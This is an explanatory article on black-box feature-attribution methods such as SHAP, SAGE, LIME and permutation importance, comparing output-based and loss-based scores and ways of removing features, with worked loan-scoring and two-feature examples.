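# Explaining black-box models: local and global, output-based and loss-based methods, and how to compare them fairly

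## What a black-box explanation method computes

Many machine-learning models, such as large neural networks and ensembles that average hundreds of decision trees, use so much arithmetic to make a prediction that nobody can follow it by reading the model. Engineers call such a model a black box. An explanation method for a black box usually gives each of the model's inputs a score that represents its influence on what the model did. People wanted to interpret fitted models long before there were black boxes. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace this interest to the linear regressions of Gauss and Legendre, whose weights a reader can interpret directly, and date the surge of work on opaque models to around 2015.

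Suppose a bank uses a model f to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. The model takes a list x of inputs, called features, such as yearly income and the number of missed payments. It returns an output f(x), here the probability of repayment. For one applicant the output is 0.30, and the bank turns her down. She wants to know which features made the probability so low. The model's developer wants to know which features make the model accurate across the bank's customers, because each feature costs money to collect.

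The applicant needs a *local explanation*, whose scores concern the model's behaviour on one input. The developer needs a *global explanation*, whose scores concern a whole dataset or population. Her question is only about the model's output, while his involves whether customers actually repaid, so he needs past loans whose outcomes the bank knows. The known outcome of a loan is its label, y, which is 1 if the customer repaid and 0 if not.

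A loss function turns an output and a label into a measure of error. Suppose the bank had lent to the applicant and she had repaid, so y = 1. Squared error, (y − f(x))², is then (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. Log loss, also called cross entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which here is −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.20. Squared error on a probability never exceeds 1, but log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches 0. An *output-based score* measures how the prediction changes, while a *loss-based score* measures how the error changes, so only the loss-based score needs a label.

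Scores of either kind describe the model. Missed payments can lower the applicant's output without causing default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) warns that such scores can be read as causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state these assumptions. The scores also don't tell an applicant what to change to get the loan. That requires a counterfactual explanation, a separate kind of tool that looks for a small change to the input that would flip the decision.

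### Working from outside the model

A *model-agnostic method* needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The user changes some inputs, runs the model again and records the new outputs, which Molnar and colleagues describe as treating the model as a closed system. Other methods use the model's internals. Saliency maps, for instance, are heatmaps over the pixels of an image, usually computed from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a pixel changes. This works for a neural network, but a decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and provides no information.

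Explanation methods that don't use a model's internals are practical because teams commonly try many kinds of model on the same data and keep whichever predicts best. A method that depends on the internals of one kind is poorly suited to this practice, as Molnar and colleagues point out. The drawback of a model-agnostic method is computation, since it may have to run the model thousands of times for a single explanation.

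The boundary between black-box methods and others is slightly blurred in two cases. Some methods retrain the model without a feature, so they need the training data and the right to retrain as well as access to inputs and outputs. Other methods use a model's internals to compute a quantity that is defined without reference to them. For example, TreeSHAP uses the structure of a tree ensemble to quickly compute the same sort of scores that KernelSHAP estimates more slowly from inputs and outputs alone.

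### Three choices that fix a method

Many explanation methods remove features from a model and record what changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 published methods that do this and showed that three choices determine each one.

An explanation method first needs a way to remove features, because most models cannot run on incomplete input. If the bank's model expects an income, the method can replace it with a fixed value, such as zero or the average, or with a random draw from the data. Alternatively, the developer can train a second model without that feature. The next choice is which behaviour to measure as the set of features changes, such as the output for one applicant or the average loss over all past loans. The last choice is how to summarise the results. With d features there are 2^d possible sets to keep, which is 4,096 sets for twelve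 features and over a billion for thirty. These are too many results to read, so a method has to condense them, usually into one score per feature.

Covert and colleagues stress that the choices are independent, so any combination yields a usable method, and that a description that omits one of them leaves the method unspecified. They tested how much the choices matter on census data, with a model that uses twelve features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Combining six ways of removing features with five summaries gave 30 explanations of the same prediction for one person. They repeated this for 256 people and measured the distances between the explanations. Fixed default values and draws from a uniform distribution produced scores far from those of the other removal methods, while two ways of drawing replacements from the data gave almost identical scores. Among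 the summaries, the average output over the sets that contain a feature differed most from the others.

These distances show that a prediction's explanation depends on choices that must be specified, but they cannot show which of the 30 explanations is right. The near-agreement between the two data-based removals may be particular to this case. The paper suggests that the features in the census data may depend only weakly on one another, or that the model may have ignored the dependence.

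### The value function and the leave-one-out score

The removal method and the behaviour being explained together define a *value function*, v(S), which gives the quantity under study when only the features in the set S are available. If D is the set of all features and ∅ is the empty set, v(D) is the value with all features available and v(∅) is the value with none. Some authors write u instead of v, and many call the function a cooperative game, with the features as players, because the most popular way to summarise it comes from game theory.

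Suppose the model has only two features, income and number of missed payments, and let v(S) be its output for the applicant. A missing feature is replaced by the value for a typical customer, who earns 40,000 and has missed no payments. The applicant earns 22,000 and has missed three payments.

| Features kept from the applicant | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40,000; 0 missed | 0.70 |
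| income | 22,000; 0 missed | 0.60 |
| missed payments | 40,000; 3 missed | 0.50 |
| both | 22,000; 3 missed | 0.30 |

The *leave-one-out score* of feature i is v(D) − v(D without i), the value with all features minus the value with feature i removed. Income gets 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, and missed payments get 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. The scores add up to −0.50, although the applicant's output is only 0.40 below that of the typical customer. Low income alone lowers the output by 0.10 and missed payments alone lower it by 0.20, but together they lower it by 0.40. The additional 0.10 comes from the interaction between the two features, and the leave-one-out scores include it in full for both.

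One could instead add each feature to an empty set, which gives −0.10 for income and −0.20 for missed payments and leaves out the joint penalty. The *Shapley value* averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features could be added. Here there are two orders, so income gets the average of −0.10 and −0.20, which is −0.15, and missed payments get −0.25. These do add up to −0.40. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) classifies effects as pure, partial or full according to how much of the interactions a score includes. All of these scores are correctly computed from the same four outputs. Which one the applicant should get depends on whether she wants to know what each entry contributed given the other, or how to divide the whole shortfall between them.

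The developer can use the same formula with another value function. Let v(S) be minus the average squared error over past loans, so that higher values are better. If the error is 0.15 with all features and rises to 0.21 when random draws replace the missed payments, that feature's leave-one-out score is −0.15 − (−0.21) = 0.06. The score now measures how much the feature contributes to accuracy, and its sign no longer shows whether the feature raises or lowers an applicant's output.

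Leave-one-out scores take little computation, since d features require only d + 1 values of v, but they can understate the importance of redundant features. Suppose that the bank stores both monthly and yearly income. Whichever column the developer drops before retraining the model, the error hardly changes, because the other column carries the same information. Both columns therefore score near zero, and a developer who dropped every feature with such a score would lose income entirely. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, note that two perfectly correlated features can matter a great deal and both appear unimportant, and they give this as a reason to look at larger sets of features.

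### Two meanings of "baseline"

The typical customer in the example above is what much of the literature calls a baseline. Experimenters also use the word for a rival method against which they test their own. Covert and colleagues note that replacing features with fixed default values is sometimes called "the baseline method", but in their paper on global importance the "baselines" are competing ways of scoring features. A warning that "the results depend on the baseline" might therefore mean that black pixels gave different scores from grey ones, or that a new method looks good only when compared with weak rivals, and these problems need different remedies.

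From here on, a *reference value* is the value put in place of a removed feature, and a *comparison method* is a competing method in a test. (Fumagalli and colleagues also use "baseline" for the constant term of their decomposition, the value with no features present. That is simply v(∅).)

A score measures a feature's contribution relative to a reference value, so changing the reference can change the score. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ with the input (1, 1), whose output is 1. With the reference (0, 0), both features have a Shapley value of ½, because the output stays at 0 unless both change to 1. With the reference (1, 0), the scores become 0 and 1, because the first feature already has its actual value. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases. Similarly, if the loan applicant were compared with a customer who has the same income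 but has never missed a payment, income would get a score of zero, however heavily the model relies on it.

### Where the common methods fall

The table classifies five widely used methods by the three choices, following Covert and colleagues. LIME has two rows because it treats images and tabular data differently. *Marginal removal* replaces a feature with values from the data regardless of the other features, while *conditional removal* draws values that fit the remaining features.

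| Method | How it removes features | Behaviour it measures | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Output for one input | Leave-one-out score |
| LIME, images | Fixed reference values, such as grey pixels | Output for one input | Coefficients of a simple additive model |
| LIME, tables | Random draws that depend on the original value | Output for one input | Coefficients of a simple additive model |
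| Permutation importance | Marginal removal | Loss over a dataset | Leave-one-out score |
| SHAP | Conditional or marginal removal; marginal in KernelSHAP | Output for one input | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Conditional by definition, marginal in the original algorithm | Loss over a dataset | Shapley value |

LIME and SAGE do not fit the scheme neatly. When LIME removes a category from a row of a table, it draws a replacement from the other categories, so the replacement still carries some information about the original value. Covert and colleagues argue that this does not fully remove the feature. SAGE is defined using conditional removal, but that is hard to compute, and the algorithm that Covert and colleagues published with it samples from the marginal distribution instead. They acknowledge that this substitution makes the scores reflect less of the information in each feature and more of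 the model's own mechanism.

A disagreement between two methods is easier to interpret when their rows differ in only one column. Permutation importance and SAGE with marginal sampling remove features in the same way and both measure loss over a dataset, so they differ mainly in the summary. They also differ in that SAGE averages the model's outputs over several draws before it computes the loss, while the usual permutation routine computes the loss for each draw. If the two rank the bank's features differently, the most likely causes are interactions and redundant features. Occlusion and SAGE differ in all three columns. If their rankings disagree, a developer cannot tell whether the zeros, the loss or the Shapley averaging is responsible, and he would learn more by changing one choice at a time.

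## Which behaviour is explained: one prediction or many, the output or the loss

For the same model, the bank's applicant needed a value function that gave the output for one person, while the developer needed one that gave minus the average error over past loans. Covert and colleagues found six value functions among the 26 removal-based methods they surveyed. All six start from F(x_S), the model's output when only the features in S are available, where x_S contains the entries of x in S. When every feature is available, F(x_D) is f(x). The definitions below work with any removal method.

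### From a single output to the average loss

The simplest value function is the output itself:

u_x(S) = F(x_S)

The subscript x shows that the function is specific to one input. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all use this function. If the model assigns probabilities to several classes, the user also has to choose a class, and may prefer the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), to the probability p.

If the user knows the label y of that input, a loss function ℓ turns the output into an error. This gives the *prediction loss*:

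v_xy(S) = −ℓ(F(x_S), y)

As before, the minus sign makes higher values better. Averaging over many inputs and their labels gives the *dataset loss*, which permutation importance and SAGE use:

v(S) = E[v_XY(S)] = −E[ℓ(F(X_S), Y)]

E[·] denotes an average over the data, and the capital letters X and Y stand for a randomly chosen input and its label.

Each of these losses has a counterpart that needs no label, because it compares the output on partial information with the model's own output on full information:

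w_x(S) = −ℓ(F(x_S), f(x)) and w(S) = E[w_X(S)]

L2X and REAL-X train a second model to pick out a few features for each input. They use w_x to find a small set of features from which the original model would reach nearly the same output. Shapley Effects, a method from the statistical study of how functions respond to their inputs, uses w. These methods compute a loss, but their results are output-based because the loss doesn't use the true outcome. A user who reads that a method "measures loss" should therefore check what the loss compares the output with.

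Covert and colleagues point out in their paper on SAGE that the function v becomes w if the model's own outputs replace the labels. A developer can therefore compute output-based scores with software written for loss-based ones, such as permutation importance, by entering the model's predictions in the label column.

INVASE, which also selects features for each input, uses the remaining value function. This function averages the prediction loss over the labels that could have occurred for the input x, so it measures how well the features predict the likely outcomes rather than the one that happened. The true distribution of labels for a given input is unknown, so a method has to estimate it.

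The average of u_x over the dataset is not on the list because it would be useless. Under conditional removal, F(X_S) has the same average, E[f(X)], for every set S, so positive and negative effects cancel and every feature scores zero. A global output-based score has to prevent this cancellation, for instance by squaring the differences.

### One model scored in several ways

Suppose a model has two independent features, X₁ and X₂, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance. The label is Y = 2X₁, but the model is f = 2X₁ + X₂, so it has wrongly learned to use X₂. The loss is squared error. We remove a feature by averaging the model's output over that feature's two values, which gives 2x₁ if only X₁ is available, x₂ if only X₂ is available, and 0 if neither is.

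The model outputs 3 at the input (1, 1) and 1 at (1, −1), and the label is 2 for both. The table gives the value functions, with the losses already negated, and the resulting leave-one-out scores.

| Features kept | Output at (1, 1) | Prediction loss at (1, 1) | Prediction loss at (1, −1) | Dataset loss | Dataset loss against the model's own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −5 |
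| X₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| X₂ | 1 | −1 | −9 | −5 | −4 |
| both | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Score of X₁** | 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| **Score of X₂** | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

X₂ has a positive score in both output-based columns and a score of −1 in every loss-based column. The model adds X₂ to an output that would otherwise equal the label, so X₂ always moves the output away from the label by 1. Averaging X₂ out reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 0.

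The loss scores of X₁ vary more. Removing X₁ at (1, 1) changes the output from 3 to 1. The output was too high by 1 and is now too low by 1, so the squared error stays the same and X₁ gets a loss score of 0, although it is the only feature that determines the label. At (1, −1), removing X₁ changes the output from 1 to −1, and the squared error rises from 1 to 9. X₁ has an output score of 2 at both inputs, so a user cannot work out the loss scores from the output scores alone.

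The dataset score of X₁ is 4, the average of 0 and 8, because the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) mirror the two in the table. A leave-one-out score is a difference between two values, so averaging the values and then subtracting gives the same result as averaging the scores. Shapley values also have this property, so SAGE's scores are the averages of the scores from LossSHAP, which divides up the loss of one prediction.

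The last column follows from the output scores. Under squared error, the leave-one-out score of w_x is (f(x) − F(x without i))², the square of the feature's output score at x. At (1, 1) the output scores 2 and 1 become 4 and 1, and in this example the squares are the same at every input. Such a score is never negative, so it measures how far a feature moves the output but not in which direction.

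Loss-based scores change with the labels even if the model stays fixed. *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data* (2021) contrasts SAGE with SHAP by noting that SAGE's scores depend on the data as well as the model, because the loss enters their definition. SHAP also uses data to fill in missing features, but its scores don't depend on the labels once the model is fixed. Suppose the true rule were Y = 2X₁ + ½X₂, so that X₂ is informative but the model gives it twice its true weight. The model then misses the label by ½ with X₂ and by the same amount in the opposite direction without it. The loss-based score of X₂ is therefore 0 at every input, although the output-based scores are unchanged.

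An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model uses postcodes could therefore get the wrong answer from a loss-based score. A score near zero can mean that the model ignores the feature, or that it uses the feature with no net gain in accuracy. The score of −1 in the two-feature example is exact, but a small negative score estimated from a limited sample may be noise. When Covert and colleagues scored the pixels of handwritten digits, for example, permutation importance gave noisy negative values to many pixels in the middle of the image, where most of the digit lies.

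### When the two global kinds of score agree

Loss-based and output-based scores for a whole dataset sometimes coincide, and the conditions under which they do help a developer to interpret a gap between them. Suppose the model is the true conditional mean, f(x) = E[Y | X = x], which is the average label among all cases with the input x. The error on partial information splits into two parts:

Y − F(X_S) = (Y − f(X)) + (f(X) − F(X_S))

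For any given input, the first bracket averages to zero, because f(X) is the average label there, while the second bracket is a fixed number. Their product therefore also averages to zero, and squaring and averaging both sides gives

E[(Y − F(X_S))²] = E[(Y − f(X))²] + E[(f(X) − F(X_S))²]

The left side is −v(S) and the last term is −w(S). The remaining term is the error that even the perfect model makes, and it doesn't depend on S. So v and w differ by a constant, which cancels whenever a method subtracts one value from another, and leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are the same for v and w. This holds for any way of removing features that uses only the inputs.

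Much of the statistical literature measures global influence on the output by a variance, Var(F(X_S)), which is how much the output still varies when only the features in S are available. Matching this quantity takes one more condition, conditional removal. F(X_S) is then the average of f(X) given X_S, and the law of total variance splits the variance of the output into a part that X_S accounts for and a part that remains:

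Var(f(X)) = Var(F(X_S)) + E[(f(X) − F(X_S))²]

Rearranging gives Var(F(X_S)) = w(S) + Var(f(X)), where the last term is again a constant. Covert and colleagues prove the full result for SAGE. If the loss is squared error, features are removed conditionally and the model equals the conditional mean, then the Shapley values of the predictive power and of the variance are equal.

With marginal removal, loss-based and variance-based scores can differ even for a perfect model. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are identical copies of a feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is Y = 2X₁ and the model is f = X₁ + X₂, so its predictions are always correct. Removing X₂ by averaging over its two values regardless of X₁ changes the output to x₁. The mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, so X₂ has a loss-based score of 1, and its score on w is also 1. But the variance of the output falls from 4 to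 1, which gives X₂ a variance-based score of 3. With conditional removal, X₁ determines X₂, so the output remains 2x₁ and all of these scores are 0.

So if v and w are computed with squared error and the same removal method, and they differ by more than sampling noise could explain, the model is not the conditional mean. In the earlier example, X₂ scored −1 on one and 1 on the other because the model's output exceeds the conditional mean by X₂. A gap between loss-based and variance-based scores can also come from the removal method alone.

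Agreement between the output-based and loss-based scores is weaker evidence than a gap. In the same example, X₁ scores 4 on both, although the model is wrong at every input. Covert and colleagues say the Shapley values coincide only for a conditional-mean model with squared error, but their proof shows only that these conditions are sufficient. A model that is too high by a constant c also gives identical scores, because under conditional removal its error adds c² to the squared loss for every set S, and the c² cancels when the losses are subtracted. A developer who finds no gap should still check whether the model's predictions are right on average.

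Covert and colleagues show a similar result for classifiers under log loss. If the model gives the true class probabilities and removal is conditional, v and w both equal, up to constants, the mutual information between the available features and the label. This measures how much knowing those features reduces uncertainty about the label, on average. Real models only approximate the true probabilities, so in practice the scores approximate the mutual information.

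### Three games

Fumagalli and colleagues sort explanation methods by a shorter list of value functions, which they call games:

- The local game is the output for one input, F(x_S).
- The global sensitivity game is the variance of the output, Var(F(X_S)).
- The global risk game is minus the expected loss, −E[ℓ(F(X_S), Y)].

The local game is the same function as u_x, the risk game is the same as v, and the sensitivity game replaces w. For the model f = 2X₁ + X₂, the variance is 5 with both features, 4 with X₁ alone and 1 with X₂ alone, so the leave-one-out scores are 4 for X₁ and 1 for X₂, as they were for w. The example with the two copies shows that the sensitivity game and w can differ when features depend on one another and removal is marginal.

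Fumagalli and colleagues computed the sensitivity game for a model that predicts house values in California. Median income explained almost none of the variance in the predicted values on its own, but it had a strong effect in combination with other features, especially latitude and longitude. These results describe what moves the model's predictions. If the model and its inputs stayed the same, replacing the recorded house values with random numbers would not change the results.

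*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the three games and notes that the local and sensitivity games need only the distribution of the inputs, while the risk game needs inputs paired with labels. It counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they describe the same behaviour and differ because of how they remove features or handle interactions. By this definition, the scores 1 and −1 for X₂ do not disagree, because they describe different behaviours. The definition is sensible for comparing methods, but a developer may still want both scores, because the difference between them revealed the model's mistake.

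The practitioner guide by Fumagalli and colleagues starts with the choice between explaining a single input and explaining the model's general behaviour. It doesn't divide general behaviour into outputs and errors, so a user who chooses a global explanation still has to decide whether to explain the model's outputs (sensitivity) or its errors (risk). *Global model-agnostic explanation methods* (Jullum and Redelmeier, 2022) does make this distinction, placing permutation importance and SAGE among the methods that measure a change in the loss, and the average size of SHAP values among those that measure a change in the model's output.

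The table below lists the question each value function answers for the bank and the data it requires beyond access to the model. If the removal method draws replacements from the data, every value function in the table requires a sample of inputs.

| Value function | Question | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output, u_x (local game) | Which features raised or lowered this applicant's probability? | None |
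| Prediction loss against own output, w_x | Which features are enough to reproduce the model's output for her? | None |
| Prediction loss, v_xy | Which features moved her prediction towards or away from what happened? | Her own outcome |
| Dataset loss against own output, w, or variance (sensitivity game) | Which features do the outputs depend on across applicants? | None |
| Dataset loss, v (risk game) | Which features does the model's accuracy depend on? | Outcomes for the whole dataset |

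The need for labels also limits which population the scores can describe. A bank learns the outcomes only of the loans it grants, so its loss-based scores cover only accepted applicants, while its output-based scores can cover everyone who applied. Even with labelled cases, the developer has to choose between the training data and data held out from training.

### The error of a single prediction

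None of the three games covers the loss for a single prediction, and few methods explain it. Of the 26 methods in the survey by Covert and colleagues, only LossSHAP and CXPlain compare a single prediction with its label. CXPlain measures how the loss changes when each feature is set to zero. It then trains a second model to predict those changes so that it can explain new inputs quickly.

One likely reason for the shortage is that people usually want a local explanation at the time of the decision, before anyone knows the outcome. If a bank refuses an applicant, it will never have an outcome on record for that person.

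In the earlier loan example, the score of income under log loss depends on the label, which is whether the applicant repaid, but the output score does not. The model gave her a 0.30 probability of repayment with all her features and 0.50 without her income, so income had an output score of −0.20. Suppose the bank had lent to her anyway. If she repaid, the score of income under log loss is ln 0.30 − ln 0.50 ≈ −0.51, because her low income moved the prediction away from what happened. If she defaulted, the score is ln 0.70 − ln 0.50 ≈ 0.34, because including her income raised the predicted probability of default from 0.50 to 0.70.

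However, a single outcome is weak evidence about the model. If 0.30 is her true chance of repaying, then three in ten such applicants will repay, and income will get a negative score for each of them even though the model is right. Averaged over both outcomes, the score is 0.3 × (−0.51) + 0.7 × 0.34 ≈ 0.08, so income improves the prediction on average. INVASE's value function measures this average. A developer who looks only at loans with surprising outcomes will see the negative scores and may blame a feature that helps overall.

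Local loss-based scores are more informative when the label is close to certain given the input, as it is for clear photographs or handwritten digits. Covert and colleagues explained a digit classifier's loss on individual images. The scores highlighted pixels inside the written digit, and also empty areas that distinguish it from other possible digits. If the classifier gets an image wrong, the scores show which pixels moved it away from the correct digit, which is what a developer needs when working through a list of errors.

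For a classifier with log loss, he can obtain these scores from ordinary output-based software, because minus the log loss is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. If he explains that log-probability, the output-based and loss-based scores are identical, provided both methods remove features in the same way. He needs the label only to determine which class to explain. If he instead explains the predicted class, he needs no label, but the scores will differ from the loss-based ones whenever the model is wrong.

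Loss-based scores can also reveal faults in the data a model receives after its release. In a test of SAGE, Covert and colleagues corrupted one feature at a time in data from a bank's telephone marketing campaign. One version shifted the month by one, and two others recorded call length in seconds or hours instead of minutes. The model's accuracy fell in all three. The month's score dropped far below its value on clean data, and the scores for call length also revealed the change of units. Since these scores are averages over individual predictions, a developer could then look for the records with the largest negative contributions. However, the scores can't be calculated until the outcomes are known, and a bank may not learn for months or years whether a customer has repaid a loan.

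## How a feature is removed: reference values, random draws and retraining

All the value functions above start from F(x_S), the output with only the features in S. An explanation method has to construct this output, and different constructions give different scores, even for a model as simple as f = 2x₁ + x₂.

### Fixed reference values

The simplest construction fills the missing columns from a fixed input r, the reference:

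F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_S̄)

Here S̄ is the set of features outside S. The model receives the original values for the features in S and the reference values for the rest, and each set requires a single run.

At the input (1, 1), the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 3. Replacing x₁ by −1 lowers the output to −1, replacing it by 0 lowers the output to 1, and replacing it by +1 changes nothing. The leave-one-out score of x₁ is therefore 4, 2 or 0, depending on the reference value. For any linear model, the score of feature j is α_j(x_j − r_j), where α_j is the feature's weight and r_j is its reference value. A user who sees only a score of 4 can't tell whether the weight is large or the reference is far from the input.

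A fixed reference can also create an *off-distribution input*, one unlike the data the model was trained on. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a black reference image, which produces mixtures of black pixels and pixels from the photograph. A classifier trained on whole photographs was not trained on such mixtures, so if its output drops, the cause may be the black pixels rather than the loss of the content they replaced.

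### Choosing a reference value

The best reference depends on the question. To explain how a customer differs from the average case, a natural reference is the average of each column. Fumagalli and colleagues show that for a linear model, this gives the same result as marginal removal. For other models, it can mislead. Suppose f = x₁² and x₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The output is 1 for every input that occurs, but the average of x₁ is 0 and f(0) = 0, so x₁ gets a score of 1 even though the output never changes. Marginal removal gives x₁ a score of 0.

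A refused applicant may care more about the approval threshold than about the average customer. Suppose the bank approves applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 0.50. Her output is 0.30, so if the reference has an output of 0.50, her Shapley values add up to −0.20. But many inputs have an output of 0.50, and the scores depend on which one is the reference. In the earlier loan example, a customer with an income of 40,000 and three missed payments has an output of 0.50. The applicant differs from him only in income, so income gets the whole −0.20. If a customer with her income and one missed payment also has an output of 0.50, using that customer as the reference gives the whole −0.20 to missed payments. A bank that explains refusals this way should report which reference it used, or average the scores over many references at the threshold.

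The reference can also be a particular person, such as a friend who got the loan. The scores then divide the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and her friend among the features. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a reference that matches the applicant on features she can't change, such as her age, so that only the other features can receive credit. This makes the explanation more useful to her, but age then scores zero even if the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi also acknowledge that a reference gives the user one more thing to choose and interpret. If no single reference stands out, they propose drawing references at random.

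The hardest question is what the model would have predicted with no information about a feature, because ordinary values carry information. Zero missed payments, for example, means a clean record, not an unknown one. The meaning of zero also depends on the units. If a model outputs twice the temperature in degrees Celsius and the input is 20 °C, replacing the temperature with 0 °C changes the output by 40. If the column is in Fahrenheit and the model converts it, replacing the temperature with 0 °F (about −17.8 °C) changes the output by about 75.6. Sundararajan and Najmi require that a feature's score not depend on its zero point or units. Always replacing the feature with zero violates this requirement, but Shapley values with a fixed reference meet it if the user converts the reference along with the data.

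Zero is neutral only if the data or the training make it so. If the developer has rescaled a column to have an average of 0, zero stands for the average case, with the same limitation for non-linear models. If the training inputs used zeros to mark missing entries, the model has learned to treat a zero as missing. Neither is true of a typical image classifier. When the background of an image is already 0, setting a background pixel to zero changes nothing, so an empty area gets a score of zero even if its emptiness distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

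### Random draws from the data

Marginal removal averages the output over values that the missing features take in the data:

F(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]

In practice, the method samples K rows, copies the missing columns from each row into the original input and averages the K outputs. For example, the model 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 3 at (1, 1). If x₁ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, half the draws lower the output to −1 and half leave it at 3. The average is 1, so x₁ scores 3 − 1 = 2.

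All the missing values in one draw come from the same row. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that this keeps the dependence among the removed features and breaks only their dependence on the features that remain. QII, another Shapley method, draws each missing feature separately and so breaks both. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with f = x₁ · x₂, where both features are 0 or both are 1, with equal chance. The average output is 0.5 when the features are drawn together and 0.25 when they are drawn separately. The Shapley values at the input (1, 1) are therefore 0.25 each with joint draws and 0.375 each with separate draws. The leave-one-out scores are 0.5 either way, because each score requires removing only one feature.

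A 2010 version of IME, an early Shapley method, draws each missing feature uniformly between its lowest and highest values. This requires only the two extremes, but it gives rare values as much weight as common ones. If one customer in the data earns a million a year, the average replacement income is about half a million.

A marginal draw uses real values but may combine them in impossible ways. If the bank stores both yearly and monthly income, removing only the monthly figure can pair a yearly income of 22,000 with a monthly income of 5,000. Fumagalli and colleagues note that such draws make the model extrapolate to regions where it had little or no training data, a problem that also affects permutation importance.

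### Draws that fit the remaining features

Conditional removal avoids impossible combinations by averaging only over cases that match the features that remain:

F(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose the two features of f = 2x₁ + x₂ agree in three-quarters of cases. When x₂ = 1, x₁ is 1 with probability ¾ and −1 with probability ¼, so its average is 0.5. Removing x₁ at (1, 1) then changes the output from 3 to 2, so the score of x₁ is 1. The score would be 2 if the features were independent and 0 if they always agreed. For independent features, conditional and marginal removal are the same.

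The conditional distributions are unknown, and a method needs a different one for almost every set of features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that exact Shapley values require a conditional average for every set except the empty and the full one. Twelve features therefore require 4,094 conditional averages.

One could average the model's output over rows that match the input exactly on S, but this fails when matches are rare. If every one of an applicant's values is unique in the data, the only matching row is her own. Sundararajan and Najmi show that F(x_S) then equals f(x) for every non-empty S, so all features get the same Shapley value whatever the model does. They examined a model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients, and noted that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give body mass index and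 sex identical scores. Accepting near matches helps, but tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations gave different scores, and they found no clear way to choose between them.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended KernelSHAP to dependent features. Their approaches include fitting a Gaussian distribution, whose conditional distributions have a simple formula, and weighting each row by its similarity to the input. The weighting needs a bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, so the user again has to decide which rows count as near. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also addresses the estimation of Shapley values for dependent features.

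Another option is to train a generative model to fill in the missing features. FIDO-CA, a method for images, draws the missing pixels from such a model. One generative model can handle every set of missing features, and if it is trained perfectly, its draws follow the conditional distribution. Covert and colleagues report that Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) used a generative model in Occlusion and LIME and improved both methods' results on numerous metrics. But a poor generative model can fill the gap with something misleading, such as another copy of the object the user meant to remove.

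A surrogate model avoids drawing replacements altogether. The developer trains a second model F to reproduce the outputs of f from incomplete inputs, with a special value marking each missing feature:

minimise over F: E_X E_S [ℓ(F(X_S), f(X))]

If ℓ is squared error, the best F gives the average of f(X) among cases that share the values x_S, which is the output under conditional removal. Frye and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, as did Covert and colleagues, who also extended it to classifiers trained with cross entropy. The sets S must be drawn independently of the inputs. If the training procedure hid income mainly when it was low, the surrogate could learn that a missing income is probably low. Covert and colleagues found this flaw in L2X, and REAL-X corrects it.

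A developer who has not yet trained the bank's model can hide random features while training it. The formula above then uses the true label Y instead of f(X), and the result is one model that handles both complete and incomplete inputs. If that model reaches the best possible loss, it also matches conditional removal.

### Retraining without the feature

The last option trains a separate model f_S on the columns in S and uses its prediction:

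F(x_S) = f_S(x_S)

Leave-one-out scores for d features require training d extra models, while exact Shapley values can require one for every subset of features. Covert and colleagues expect retraining to approximate conditional removal best, because each model has a fairly simple task, but it takes too much computation for data with many features.

Retraining matches conditional removal only if every model, including the original, is as good as possible. The faulty model from the previous section, f = 2X₁ + X₂ with the label Y = 2X₁, gave X₁ an output score of 2 at (1, 1). Because X₂ doesn't predict the label, a new model trained on X₂ alone would output 0, which gives X₁ a score of 3. The score changes because the retrained model doesn't repeat the original model's mistake of adding X₂. Retraining therefore suits a developer who is deciding which data to collect, but not a customer who wants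 to know how the bank's existing model scored her.

The table compares the options, with K as the number of draws.

| Way of removing features | Preparation | Runs per set | Inputs the original model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Choice of r | 1 | Mixtures of the input and the reference |
| Marginal removal | Sample of rows | K | Mixtures of the input and other rows |
| Conditional removal with estimated or generated draws | Estimated distribution or trained generative model | K | Realistic inputs, if the estimate is good |
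| Surrogate | One extra model | 1, on the surrogate | Only complete, real inputs |
| Retraining | One extra model per set | 1, on the new model | Only complete, real inputs |

### Replacements that leave information behind

A method has removed a feature only if its result doesn't depend on that feature's original value. Covert and colleagues therefore require F to give the same output for any two inputs x and x′ that agree on the features in S. All the options above meet this requirement, but two popular replacements do not.

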